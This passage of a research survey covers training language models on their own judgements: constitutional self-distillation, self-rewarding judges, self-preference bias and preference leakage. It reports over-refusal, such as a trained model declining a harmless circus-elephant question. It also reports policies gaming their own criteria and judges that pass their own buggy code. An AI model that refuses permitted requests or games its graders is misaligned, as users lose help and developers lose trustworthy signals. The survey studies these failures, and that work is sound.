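The extra text can also be a set of principles. In *Rethinking Reward Supervision* (2026), the copy reads a rubric written for the question, so the policy learns from the individual criteria rather than from a single combined score. *PolicyAlign* (2026) uses the text of a safety policy.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional On-Policy Safety Distillation*, found a serious problem with this approach. They trained Qwen3-VL-4B, which handles images and text, with a safety constitution in the copy's prompt. Model judges then compared its answers with the untrained model's, which score 50% by definition.

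| Training | Safety win rate | Helpfulness win rate | Compliance with safe requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0% | 50.0% | 95.0% |
| Self-distillation from the constitution | 64.5% | 25.0% | 96.6% |
| GRPO | 63.8% | 50.7% | 51.8% |
| Self-distillation from a recalibrated copy | 77.8% | 81.3% | 94.8% |
| Recalibrated copy plus a reward | 84.2% | 75.3% | 97.1% |

Plain self-distillation made the model safer but also terse and over-cautious. When asked about training elephants for a circus, the original model described the methods and condemned them, while the trained model began by saying it couldn't help.

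The policy's answers shared few words with the constitution, so it wasn't reciting it. The copy wrote shorter, more cautious answers once it had the constitution in its prompt, and the loss reinforced this. KL divergence in this direction heavily penalises the policy for anything the copy would rarely write. *PolicyAlign* chooses this direction to rule out unsafe answers, but here it also ruled out detailed ones. When Wen and colleagues added a term that preserves variety, helpfulness recovered to 45.9% but the safety win rate fell back to 50.8%.

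GRPO reached similar safety without losing helpfulness in these comparisons, although its compliance with safe requests fell sharply. The comparisons don't isolate the effect of training on text rather than scores, because GRPO's reward counted helpfulness directly while the constitution was about safety.

The remedy was to fine-tune the copy before distillation. Half of the fine-tuning data paired the constitution with the base model's own ordinary answers, so that reading the constitution no longer made the copy terse. The other half used safe answers that frontier models wrote using the constitution and the base model then rephrased. Those stronger models probably account for some of the gain. The method's advantage was smaller on another model, InternVL-3.5-8B, where the method scored 84.2% for safety and 82.5% for helpfulness, against 79.3% and 84.0% for ordinary distillation from a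 fine-tuned teacher.

### Training only on the explanation

*Shockingly Simple Self-Retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL* (Light, Cui et al., 2026) trains a model on the critique itself. Qwen3.5-4B attempts a programming task, sees the available feedback, and writes an account of a decision that mattered and what to learn from it. Fine-tuning then uses only the account's tokens, not the attempt's.

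The model nevertheless got better at the tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, it went from 44.2% to 49.2% after 20 updates, while GRPO reached 48.0% after 40. On two tasks where all 64 initial attempts had failed, it came to succeed in 1.75% and 3.29% of attempts. Learning to write critiques can therefore improve a model's other behaviour, at least in programming. Light and colleagues did not test whether explaining a breach of a principle makes a model less likely to repeat it.

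### How a wrong critique spreads

In the grocery-store example from 2022, one critique objected that mentioning the law was bad for children, though no children were present. The damage from such a critique depends on how training uses it.

In Critique-GRPO, a wrong critique can do harm only if the rewrite it produces scores well. If dropping the law makes the answer worse and the judge scores it lower, training makes the rewrite less probable. Zhang and colleagues checked rewrites against an answer key, and they also had the critic redo any critique that contradicted it. When they swapped "correct" and "incorrect" in the critiques, the policy's choices became far more random and its performance fell. A constitutional pipeline has no answer key, so a model that both writes the critique and scores the rewrite may reward a mistake that its own critique introduced.

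When the answers are stored, the mistake becomes a fixed training example, which a developer can at least look for before training, as OpenAI did with its filter.

On-policy self-distillation has no such checkpoint. A copy that has read the objection about children will assign a lower probability to mentions of the law, so training suppresses them even if the original answer was good. This pressure can be strong. *EOPSA* (2026), another safety method, instructs the copy to refuse requests labelled harmful with "absolutely no partial compliance" and to answer those labelled harmless without refusals or disclaimers. If a harmless chemistry question is mislabelled harmful, training will discourage the whole of a helpful answer.

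Training on explanations has a similar weakness. Light and colleagues did not filter the explanations for quality, so a model that misdiagnosed its failure would train on the wrong explanation.

Some methods limit the damage by using feedback selectively. *A Brief Overview* (2026), a survey of self-distillation, describes GATES, which relies on agreement among several samples from the tutor instead of assuming that the tutor is right. *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026) combines rewriting with distillation. The student rewrites its answer from the last error onwards, then trains on the new text with guidance from a teacher that is given the critique. Without a valid critique, the method uses ordinary distillation.

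Wen and colleagues' version with a reward offers another safeguard. Its advantage for each token is

$$A_t = R\,\big(1 + \lambda\, \mathrm{sgn}(R)\, d_t\big)$$

where *R* is the answer's score relative to its group, $d_t$ measures how much the copy favours the token, and λ sets the copy's influence. As long as λ$d_t$ stays between −1 and 1, the score alone decides whether a token becomes more or less probable, and the constitution changes only by how much. A misleading prompt then can't turn praise for a good answer into a penalty, provided that the score is right. This protection had a price in two of the three models, which scored slightly lower for both safety and helpfulness in the same comparisons than they did with the copy alone.

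## Letting the judge change along with the model it trains

Dineen and colleagues froze QA-LIGN's judge at the start of training, so it applied the same standard throughout. If the current policy does the judging instead, every update to the policy also changes the judge.

If the judge is frozen, a rise in the average score must come from a change in the answers, because the standard stays fixed. But a frozen judge can't learn to recognise the subtler faults that remain once the policy has stopped making obvious ones. Its blind spots also stay the same for the whole run, which gives the policy time to find them. A judge that changes with the policy may get better at spotting faults as the policy improves, and it needs no second model in memory. But it may also get worse, and scores may then rise only because the judge has become more lenient.

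A judge that only becomes more lenient does little harm until scores reach the top of the scale and tie, because GRPO and DPO use only the differences between answers to the same prompt. The damage comes from changes in how the judge ranks answers, such as a growing preference for long ones.

### Self-Rewarding Language Models

The best-known experiment with a moving judge comes from Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*. They argued that human preference data limit how good a reward model can become, and that freezing the reward model prevents it from improving during training. Starting from the pretrained Llama 2 70B, they ran this loop:

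1. Supervised fine-tuning on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of judging produces the first model. The judging examples came from answers that people had ranked. A model wrote a justification and a score for each answer, and the team kept those whose scores agreed with the human ranking.
2. A separate, fixed model writes new prompts, and the current model writes four answers to each.
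3. The current model scores each answer out of 5, with a point each for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. It does this three times, and the pipeline averages the scores.
4. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers become a preference pair, unless their scores are equal.
5. DPO trains the current model on the pairs, and the result returns to step 2 as both writer and judge.

The judge therefore stays fixed within a round and changes between rounds. The first round of DPO used 3,964 pairs and the second 6,942.

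| Model | Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | Average answer length (characters) | Judge's agreement with human rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (fine-tuned only) | 9.94% | 1,092 | 78.7% |
| Second | 15.38% | 1,552 | 80.4% |
| Third | 20.44% | 2,552 | 81.7% |

The judge improved even though the DPO pairs contained no examples of judging. Yuan and colleagues suggest that a model that gets better at following instructions also gets better at following the instruction to judge. However, most of the improvement came from people, through the judging examples in step 1. Those examples raised agreement by 13.6 points from 65.1%, and the two rounds of self-training added only 3 more.

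Answers also became more than twice as long, and the win rates, which were based on GPT-4's judgments, aren't adjusted for length. The researchers acknowledge that length may have contributed to the gains. They also did their own blind comparison of answers to 50 prompts and found a growing advantage over a fine-tuned baseline. Mathematics and reasoning improved much less than writing or the humanities, and accuracy on GSM8K fell from 60.3% to 57.7% over the two rounds. When the model can't solve a problem, its judgments of its own answers provide little useful training signal. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) tries to address this by having the model judge single steps of a solution and train on pairs of steps.

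The loop also used an outside model, Claude 2, to compare saved versions of the model and decide when each DPO run should stop. The wording of the scoring prompt mattered too. The same model's agreement with people was 65.1% when the prompt listed points to add up, but only 26.6% when it described five quality levels. That difference is far larger than anything the judge gained from self-training. Yuan and colleagues ran no safety evaluation, so the experiment doesn't show whether a judge applying a constitution would improve in the same way.

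#### What the theory covers

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) offers theoretical guarantees for iterative self-rewarding, but its reward is the log-probability that the current model assigns to an answer rather than a written judgement. With β = 1, optimising this reward squares the model's probabilities and rescales them. If the model gives one answer a probability of 60% and the only other answer 40%, one round moves them to 69% and 31%, and a second to about 84% and 16%. This helps if the model's most probable answer is the best one, and otherwise makes a worse answer more likely. The result is weak evidence about a judge that reads an answer against a principle.

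### Training the judging skill as well

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) adds a step that trains the model directly to judge. Llama-3-8B-Instruct writes seven answers to each prompt and judges each one 11 times. For the answer whose scores vary most, the same model then compares its judgements in pairs and picks the one that applied the scoring criteria more accurately. The best and worst judgements form a preference pair, and DPO trains the model on these pairs and the usual pairs of answers.

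The method also controls length. The winner is the shortest answer in the top part of the score range, which isn't always the highest-scoring answer, and the loser is the longest answer in the bottom part. For example, if the scores for a prompt run from 2 to 5 and each part covers 40% of the range, the winner is the shortest answer scoring at least 3.8 and the loser is the longest scoring at most 3.2.

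The researchers compared this with the original self-rewarding loop, after adding the same kind of length control to that loop. The table gives length-adjusted win rates against GPT-4 Turbo.

| Round | Self-Rewarding | Meta-Rewarding |
|---|---|---|
| Before the loop | 25.5% | 25.5% |
| 1 | 26.9% | 27.9% |
| 2 | 30.4% | 32.7% |
| 3 | 34.9% | 35.5% |
| 4 | 35.5% | 39.4% |

Answers stayed at about 2,000 characters throughout, so these gains are better evidence of improvement than the 2024 win rates for Llama 2. Most of the gain came without training the judge. The extra four points in the last round may not come from better judging either. After four rounds, the two models agreed with GPT-4 almost equally often on pairs they had picked themselves (79.3% and 78.4%, excluding ties). On 170 pairs that GPT-4 had picked, Meta-Rewarding led by 57.4% to 53.0%, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

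The judge received this training only in the first two rounds. By then the model strongly favoured judgements that gave higher scores or came first in the prompt, and the researchers say the position bias hindered further improvement. Adding a level of judging had moved the problem to the model's comparisons of judgements, because nothing outside the model checked them.

### Frozen and moving judges compared

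Ye, Yue and colleagues (2025) ran a more direct test in *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning*. They trained Qwen3-32B with a variant of GRPO on 4,000 medical conversations from HealthBench. A frozen copy of Qwen3-32B graded the answers in one run, and the current policy graded them in the others. GPT-4.1 then scored the trained models on a harder set of 1,000 conversations.

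The untrained model scored 0.147. Training with the frozen grader raised this to 0.446, and training with the moving grader raised it to 0.486, or 0.500 when the grader sampled its verdicts with more randomness. The policy's agreement with physicians' verdicts didn't decline during training. The moving grader also halved the time spent computing rewards while using half as many GPUs, because the team no longer needed a separate set to run the grader.

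Physicians had written the criteria, about 11 for each conversation, and this probably explains much of the stability, because the policy could change how it applied a criterion but not the criterion itself. Training on synthetic conversations instead still improved the model, but by less than training on the expert data. The self-graded policy reached the maximum answer length sooner than the other policy, and its answers became less clear and concise as they grew. Some of its advantage may therefore come from covering more criteria in longer answers.

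#### When a critic's advice goes stale

A judge that writes critiques can become outdated even if its standard remains sound, because the policy's mistakes change. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *No More Stale Feedback*, trained a critic alongside models that act in simulated environments, such as an online shop or a science laboratory. The policy makes an attempt, the critic writes eight critiques of it, and the policy tries again with each critique in its prompt. An external reward scores the attempts from 0 to 1. If the score moves from $s_0$ to $s_1$, the critic's reward is

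$$\log \frac{1 - s_0 + 0.1}{1 - s_1 + 0.1}$$

The critic receives a reward of 0.05 for raising a score from 0.1 to 0.15, but 0.29 for raising it from 0.9 to 0.95. Without this weighting, it would receive little reward for finding the last small faults in a good attempt.

Freezing the critic lowered Qwen3-4B's average score on four tasks by 8.3 points (the paper reports 9.25, but its individual scores give 8.3) and Qwen2.5-7B's by 6.0 points. On the science laboratory task, Qwen3-4B scored 82.9 with a critic that trained alongside it, 79.1 with plain GRPO and 68.6 with the frozen critic, so the frozen critic's advice was worse than no advice. However, the frozen critic had received no critique training, so it is hard to tell how much of the loss came from staleness and how much from lack of skill. The clearest sign of staleness is in the shopping task, where the frozen critic did well early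 on and then fell behind.

This method updates the critic but keeps the reward fixed. Li and colleagues warn that the critic may learn to exploit a biased reward, and that the policy may then inherit the fault.

### Models that write their own criteria

A policy that writes its own criteria has more freedom than one that only applies them, since it can make them easier to meet. *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics* (Sheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studies such a policy in mathematics. One Qwen3 model both solves problems and proposes criteria for good reasoning, such as avoiding tangents. A separate frozen model checks which solutions meet each criterion.

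The method keeps a criterion only if meeting it correlates with getting the right answer. Suppose the model solves a problem eight times and gets it right four times. If three of the right solutions and one of the wrong ones meet a criterion, the correlation is 0.5, which is above the required 0.2, so the method keeps the criterion. If all eight solutions meet the criterion, the method discards it. The model receives one reward for solutions that meet the remaining criteria and another for the share of its proposed criteria that the method keeps.

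To test the criteria on their own, the researchers removed the reward for correct answers. Accuracy still rose steadily. When they replaced the scores with random numbers, accuracy didn't improve and dropped suddenly after about 200 steps. The criteria therefore provided real information, but the run without the correctness reward still depended on labels, because known answers determined which criteria counted.

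Adding the criteria to the ordinary reward for correct answers modestly raised average accuracy across seven tests, from 46.9% to 48.3% for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 42.1% to 42.9% for the 4-billion one. The criteria became more predictive of correct answers and harder for the policy to satisfy only when training included a reward for writing useful criteria; without that reward, they became no more predictive and steadily easier to satisfy. Sheng and colleagues did not test the method on tasks without checkable answers, which is where most constitutional principles apply.

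#### Guarding against trivial criteria

Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Think-with-Rubrics*, applied the idea to general instructions. The policy, Qwen3-8B, first writes a list of criteria and then an answer, and a separate trained verifier checks the answer against the list. The easiest way to score well would be to write one or two criteria that any answer meets. The team therefore gives a bonus that depends on the number of criteria, *n*:

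$$\max\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{|n - 10|}{5}\right)$$

Ten criteria earn the full bonus, seven earn 0.4, and five or fewer earn nothing. When the researchers removed the bonus, the average number of criteria on a set of open-ended tasks fell from 8.3 to 4.5, and the share of experts' criteria that the answers met fell from 50.1% to 45.6%. The remaining criteria were often broad and merged several requirements. The bonus depends only on the number of criteria, not their quality, so a policy could still earn all of it with ten trivial ones.

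The researchers also varied whether the verifier rewarded answers using the policy's own criteria, reference criteria from an existing dataset, or both. They then gave the trained policies' criteria to another model and measured how accurately it judged answers using those criteria.

| Criteria used for the reward | Instruction-following | Accuracy of another judge using the policy's criteria |
|---|---|---|
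| None (supervised stage only) | 53.2% | 71.7% |
| Reference | 56.8% | 74.6% |
| The policy's own | 57.2% | 68.1% |
| Both | 57.9% | 73.6% |

A policy rewarded only for meeting its own criteria wrote better answers but worse criteria. Yu and colleagues conclude that such criteria work as notes that keep the model consistent while it writes, not as general standards of quality. This is a risk for constitutional training, where the criteria are supposed to express what the developer wants, because better answers on a benchmark would not reveal that the policy's reading of the constitution had drifted. Even this policy had outside help at the start, because the supervised stage taught it from criteria and answers written by Gemini 2.5 Flash.

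### DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2

At least two developers of large models have reported using a model's own judgements in training. DeepSeek trained its 671-billion-parameter V3 model with GRPO and used fixed rules wherever it could check an answer, for example by running test cases on code. For broader questions, the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes using "the constitutional AI approach", with V3's own votes as a source of feedback. According to the report, adding further constitutional inputs lets the model optimise in the direction those inputs set.

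Voting raised V3's accuracy on RewardBench from 87.0% to 89.6%, slightly above the best Claude 3.5 Sonnet result in the same comparison, 88.7%. The gain is small for six votes. If a judge is right 87% of the time on every question and its errors are independent, the majority of five votes is right about 98% of the time. Most of V3's errors must therefore recur from one vote to the next, and voting can't remove those. DeepSeek credits the method with a significant improvement in subjective evaluations but gives no figure for its separate effect and doesn't specify whether the voting model changed during reinforcement learning.

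According to Moonshot, its 2025 model Kimi K2 acts as its own critic on tasks without checkable answers, such as writing a research report, and scores its attempts against rubrics. Training continuously updates the critic using the current policy's attempts at tasks that a program can check.

*Kimi K2*, aakashkumarnain's summary of the technical report, adds that the critic first learned from a mixture of public and in-house preference data. It then ranked answers by comparing them in pairs under several sets of rubrics, some written by people, and could set the weight of each. According to a tutorial by the cloud company DigitalOcean, the rubrics include clarity, fluent conversation and objectivity as criteria, and forbid opening with praise or justifying the answer. Both bans make sense for a self-judging model, since flattery and self-justification are easy ways to make an answer look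 better to a judge.

Moonshot has not disclosed the training methods for the later Kimi K2.6, so it is unclear whether the company still uses this critic.

### Anchoring a moving judge

Checkable tasks can correct a judge that changes during training because they show when its verdict is wrong. Suppose the policy writes eight solutions to a mathematics problem and a program finds that three are correct. If the judge ranks a wrong solution above a correct one, training can make that verdict less likely. Because the current policy wrote the solutions, the judge trains on the policy's current mistakes, which a fixed set of old examples can't provide.

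Moonshot is relying on this skill to carry over to tasks that no program can check. That is plausible for faults such as a contradiction or an ignored instruction, which look much the same in an essay as in a proof. It is less plausible for principles about tone or respect for the user's choices. A critic could become excellent at mathematics and still prefer preachy answers.

Human labels can cover those principles. A developer could have people compare some answers under the constitution, keep those comparisons out of training, and test each new version of the judge on them before it labels any data. The test has to be fairly large. If a judge is right 80% of the time on 500 pairs, the standard error is about 1.8 percentage points, so a two-point drop could be noise. The test also needs fresh answers. In the Meta-Rewarding experiment, the judge's agreement with human rankings rose at first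 but did not keep its gains in later rounds, probably because the model's answers had moved away from the human-written ones in the test.

Training on outside labels can also help, but mainly when the judge is weak. Ye and colleagues mixed 1,000 GPT-4.1 verdicts into their training data. Qwen3-8B's score on the hard medical conversations rose from 0.354 to 0.380, but Qwen3-32B did worse than with its own grading alone. They suspect that the larger model already graded well enough and that the second task interfered with the first.

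*Reward Engine* (2026) freezes the reward while training or selection relies on it, which keeps the target stable, but lets the developer correct the judge between these periods. It tests the reward on counterexamples before use and accepts a repair only if the repaired version still handles the cases collected so far. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (July 2026) recommends related safeguards for training on critiques, including filtering out poor critiques and using different models as critics.

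Criteria need updating too. *When the Critic Falls Behind* (2026) gives a model reports of failed and successful runs and asks it for criteria that separate them. It also lists existing criteria that flag nearly every run, so the model can replace them with more selective ones. The method needs an independent record of which runs succeeded, which a constitution rarely provides.

Selecting criteria by how well they separate answers also suits some principles better than others. If every answer in a group refuses to help with a weapon, they all score the same on the criterion for refusing, and Sheng and colleagues' rule would discard that criterion for that prompt. This loses nothing on that prompt, but a developer who then deleted the criterion from the rubric would have no check if a later policy began to comply with such requests.

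## Errors the judge shares with the model it grades

Human labels can show that a judge makes mistakes, but how much those mistakes harm training depends on whether they are random or systematic.

### Random and systematic errors

Suppose one principle is that the model should respect the user's choices. A dataset contains 1,000 pairs of answers, each with one that respects the user's choices and one that lectures the user. Two judges label every pair, and each gets 20% of the labels wrong. Judge A makes its mistakes at random. Judge B is always right except on the 200 pairs about health, where it always prefers the lecture.

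Judge A's labels favour the respectful answer by 800 to 200, so the preference model learns a score gap of log(800/200) ≈ 1.39. The noise shrinks the gap but doesn't reverse it, and more labels make the estimate more precise. With β = 0.1, the best policy under the shared objective multiplies the odds of the respectful answer by 4¹⁰, or about a million. The policy would follow the principle far more reliably than judge A's labels did.

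On health questions, a preference model trained on judge B's labels learns to favour lectures with near certainty. More labels from judge B reinforce the mistake, and the policy learns it too. A developer who checked the judges against an answer key would measure 80% accuracy for both. Splitting the results by topic would reveal judge B's error only if the developer looked at health separately.

### Measuring self-preference

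Self-preference is the most studied systematic error of this kind. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, model it as a bonus *b* that a judge adds to the score of its own answer:

$$P(\text{judge picks its own answer}) = \sigma(\delta + b)$$

Here δ is the true quality of the judge's own answer minus that of the other answer. If the two answers are equally good and *b* is 0.5, the judge picks its own 62% of the time.

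If a policy judges its own answers and adds a constant bonus to each, the bonus cancels when two of those answers are compared in a pair or when several are compared within a GRPO group. The bonus therefore matters mainly when a pair mixes answers from different models, or when a developer uses the judge to compare the trained model with others.

A bonus that varies between the policy's own answers doesn't cancel when those answers are compared. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which judges rated predictable text more highly than people did. A judge with this bias would favour the policy's most typical answers even when every candidate came from the policy.

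#### The 2024 experiment

The best-known early study is Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B summarised news articles, then compared their own summaries with those written by people and the other models. The prompts didn't reveal who wrote each summary, and the researchers averaged the results over both orders of presentation to reduce position bias.

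For each pair of models, the two self-preference rates added up to more than 100%. If one model prefers its own summaries 60% of the time and the other prefers its own 55% of the time, at least one must be misjudging. The sum doesn't show which model is biased, or by how much.

GPT-4 could also pick out its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 exceeded 90% after fine-tuning on 500 examples, and versions that recognised their own text better preferred it more. Panickssery and colleagues suspected that recognition causes the preference. When they added false author labels, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched to favouring the summaries labelled as their own on one dataset, but showed no clear change on the other.

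#### Allowing for quality

A model may prefer its own answers because they are better. Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answers over Llama 3.1 70B's 52.3% of the time, and a panel of three other models chose them 54.5% of the time. Chen and colleagues therefore measure bias by subtracting the panel's rate from the judge's. The panel agreed with human annotators 74% of the time in a check on 100 pairs.

Small models scored high for bias on this measure, but a judge can score high without favouring its own answers. Qwen2.5-0.5B scored 41.7 percentage points and Qwen2.5-14B only 2.1. A judge that chose at random would pick its own answers half the time, so it would score 42 points if those answers deserved to win only 8% of comparisons.

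### The sceptical case

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) control for this kind of incompetence in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*. They start with cases in which the judge's own answer deserved to lose to a reference answer. They then replace the judge's answer with another model's answer to the same question, one that also deserved to lose to that reference, and ask the judge again. The question is just as hard, but the judge no longer has an answer of its own to favour. They measure self-preference as the difference between the two votes.

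The researchers reran four earlier studies in this way, with 16 models, nine datasets and 37,448 pairs. On average, 89.6% of the measured self-preference disappeared. Results from half of the experiments were no longer statistically significant, and 44% showed no bias or a bias against the judge's own answers.

| Judge and task | Average vote for its own inferior answer | Excess over its vote for another model's inferior answer |
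|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, general instructions | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
| Llama 3.2 3B, mathematics | 30.6% | −5.1 points |
| GPT-4, news summaries (XSUM) | 47.2% | −22.8 points |
| Gemma 2 9B, general instructions | 43.5% | +22.9 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B, knowledge questions | 65.4% | +23.3 points |

Qwen2.5-0.5B's judgments were close to chance. GPT-4's result, from one of the two news datasets used in 2024, is in the opposite direction but is based on only 104 cases.

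Judges varied widely around the 10.4% average. The average includes judges whose measured bias fell by more than 100% because they turned out to vote against themselves, and their results offset those of judges that favour themselves. Gemma 2 9B kept more than half of its measured bias on general instructions. Larger models tended to keep more than smaller ones. On average, about 1% of the measured bias remained in mathematics, 21% on general instructions and 32% on questions about truthfulness.

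The control has limits. One substituted answer may have been much worse than the other, even though both deserved to lose. On open-ended tasks, other models decided which answers deserved to lose. The control could also miss a bias towards the judge's whole model family if the substitute came from another model in that family. Roytburg and colleagues tried two stricter ways of matching answers and got similar results.

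Their result is mostly favorable for training, because a judge that can't tell which answer is better and votes close to 50% adds noise that largely averages out. But an unsure judge may instead favor answers for their length or confident tone, and these errors are systematic even if they have nothing to do with who wrote the answer.

### What newer measurements find

*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared answers that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored as equal in quality. A judge counted as preferring its own answer only if it chose that answer in both presentation orders. The study then subtracted a baseline from the rate at which the judge preferred its own answers. The baseline was how often the same judge chose a given answer when both came from other models. Of 20 models, eight significantly favoured themselves, nine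 significantly disfavoured themselves, and three showed no significant bias. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answers 74% of the time, against a baseline of 43%. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 19% and 42%.

Ansari and colleagues tested more recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Eight models answered 620 questions from practising doctors, and each then ranked all eight answers without labels showing which model wrote each one. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other seven judges did. All eight models favoured their own answers, with or without a rubric. Adding the labels weakened the bias slightly, by 0.09 positions, so the bias didn't depend on them.

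Holding the answer fixed removes differences in quality, but it doesn't explain why the judges disagree. A model that rates a certain drug as the best treatment will recommend it when writing and reward that recommendation when judging. That would count as self-preference here even if the model had no tendency to favour text because it wrote it. This explanation is more worrying for training, because the judge will approve mistakes it shares with the policy.

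In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) asked judges whether code passed particular tests, so a program could check their answers. When code failed a test, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to mark it as passing if the code was its own rather than an unrelated model's. These errors were rare, since GPT-5's overall accuracy was 97%. Its ratio stayed at about 14 on the two groups of problems that were hardest to judge. For GPT-OSS-120B, the ratio fell from 6 to about 1 in the hardest group, as we would expect if problem difficulty explained the gap. Grouping problems this way is a looser control than matching wrong answers to the same question.

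One likely reason for GPT-5's result is that it fixed the bugs it could recognise while writing, leaving only those it couldn't. If so, the judge misses these bugs for the same reason the policy made them, and even a perfectly clear rubric won't help.

Not every study finds a bias. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found no significant preference for a judge's own model family after subtracting human scores and the shared view of judges from other families. The largest estimated difference was 0.035 standard deviations.

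### Correcting the judge

*Breaking the Mirror* (Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tests steering vectors as a way to reduce a judge's bias toward its own outputs. Steering vectors are fixed adjustments added to a model's internal activations while it runs. The judge, Llama 3.1 8B, compared its own news summaries with GPT-3.5's, and three other models decided which summary was better. Three of the four steering vectors flipped 97% of the judge's unwarranted votes for its own summaries. Adding a reminder about the bias to the judge's prompt flipped none, and training the judge with DPO flipped 49%.

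The same vectors also flipped many correct votes.

| Correction | Unwarranted votes for itself flipped | Warranted votes for itself flipped | Correct votes for the other model flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 49% | 11% | 8% |
| Optimised vector, authors hidden | 97% | 47% | 50% |
| Averaged vector, authors hidden | 97% | 87% | 23% |
| Averaged vector, authors shown | 97% | 93% | 20% |

With 100 votes of each kind, the optimised vector would correct 97 votes and spoil 97 others. Either averaged vector would spoil more than it corrected, while DPO would correct 49 and spoil 19. DPO therefore looks better for labelling training data, even though it corrects fewer votes than the optimised vector. Roytburg and colleagues, several of whom worked on both papers, warn in their later study that such corrections may target the judge's uncertainty instead of a real preference for itself.

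Simpler changes help somewhat. Yang and colleagues had judges compare answers separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then took the majority verdict, which cut the bias by 31.5% on average. Chen and colleagues had another model rewrite both answers in the same style, which reduced Llama 3.1 8B's bias from 18.7 to 7.2 points. Pombal and colleagues found that a committee of judges from five model families reduced self-preference without eliminating it.

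### Preference leakage

A different judge model isn't necessarily independent of the policy, because the policy may have learned from that model or a related one. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) use the title term for the inflated scores a judge gives to a model trained on data from that judge or a related model.

Three teacher models, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, answered the same 30,000 prompts, and a separate student was then fine-tuned on each set of answers. The students started from the pretrained versions of Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-14B so that they would not already have learned from other models' answers. The three teachers then judged the students against each other.

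The leakage score measures the percentage by which a teacher's win rate for its own student exceeds the average of the two teachers' win rates for that student. If GPT-4o gives its student a 60% win rate and Gemini gives the same student 40%, the average is 50% and GPT-4o's figure is 20% above it. The score averages this excess over the two students.

With Mistral students, the score was 23.6% for the judges GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, and −0.1% for GPT-4o and Llama. The score depends on the two judges disagreeing, so it can't detect a bias they share, and the −0.1% doesn't prove that GPT-4o and Llama are impartial.

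Li and colleagues then varied how the judge was related to the model that wrote the training data, using Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini.

| Who wrote the training data | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| The judge itself | 23.6% |
| A model trained on the judge's answers, using the same prompts | 19.3% |
| A model trained on the judge's answers, using different prompts | 22.3% |
| A close relative of the judge | 8.9% |
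| A more distant relative of the judge | 2.8% |

Passing the data through an intermediate model hardly reduced the leakage. This matters for any developer who uses one generation of a model to write data for the next, then judges the result with a model related to both.

Leakage was 23.6% with supervised fine-tuning but only 5.2% with DPO on the teachers' preference labels. This makes sense because a full answer carries its writer's style, while a label only selects between existing answers. In a constitutional pipeline, revisions are therefore a more likely source of leakage than preference labels.

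The judges couldn't reliably recognise their students' answers, but a small classifier trained for the task identified which student had written an answer 82% of the time. Paraphrasing the answers to remove their style cut the leakage for GPT and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%, which suggests that much of the leakage comes from style. In a separate test against human labels, adjusting GPT-4's verdicts using held-out examples reduced its bias towards its students from 17.8 to 7.3 points.

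Leakage can make a training method look better than it is, as may have happened in the soft-label DPO experiments with PaLM 2.

### What a model can learn from its own judgement

Self-judging can improve a model only if the model is better at judging answers than at writing them. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines the generation-verification gap as the change in the average quality of answers after the judge filters or reweights them.

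Suppose a model answers 40% of questions correctly and, as a judge, accepts 80% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones. The accepted answers are right 64% of the time, since 0.32 / (0.32 + 0.18) = 0.64. The gap between this and the model's original accuracy is 24 percentage points. If the judge accepted right and wrong answers equally often, the gap would be zero, no matter how strict the judge was.

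The gap varied greatly with the task and model size. On 4-by-4 Sudoku puzzles, Qwen2-72B was right 8.8% of the time, and filtering its answers by its own verdicts added 17 points. The smaller Qwen2 models gained almost nothing, even though checking a finished Sudoku is easy in principle. On trivia questions, no Qwen2 model gained as much as one point.

Song and colleagues also repeated the cycle of filtering and fine-tuning on school mathematics problems. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds for models of every size tested. The models became more accurate on a single try but solved a smaller share of problems when given many tries, probably because the judge rejected correct but unusual answers and training then removed them. A stronger judge widened the gap, which is the main argument for using an outside judge when one is available.

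Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, offer a possible explanation for the trivia result. They taught eight open models invented facts and found that the models could confirm a fact before they could produce it. This gap narrowed with further training. Only facts that a model has seen often enough to confirm, but not often enough to produce, therefore leave room for self-improvement. The two studies measured the gap differently, so this may not be the whole explanation.

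#### Sharpening

Information theory raises a basic objection to self-training, which is that processing a model's own outputs can't create information the model lacks. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, accept this but argue that self-training can still help by making existing knowledge easier to use. They call this sharpening, because it shifts probability towards answers the model already rates highly.

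A model can rate a given answer with little compute, but finding its highest-rated answer may require an impractical search through all possible answers. Training on the best of many samples does part of that search in advance, so the trained model can then give answers like those on the first try. In tests of seven models on six tasks, picking the most probable of 50 sampled answers often beat the usual method of choosing the most probable token at each step.

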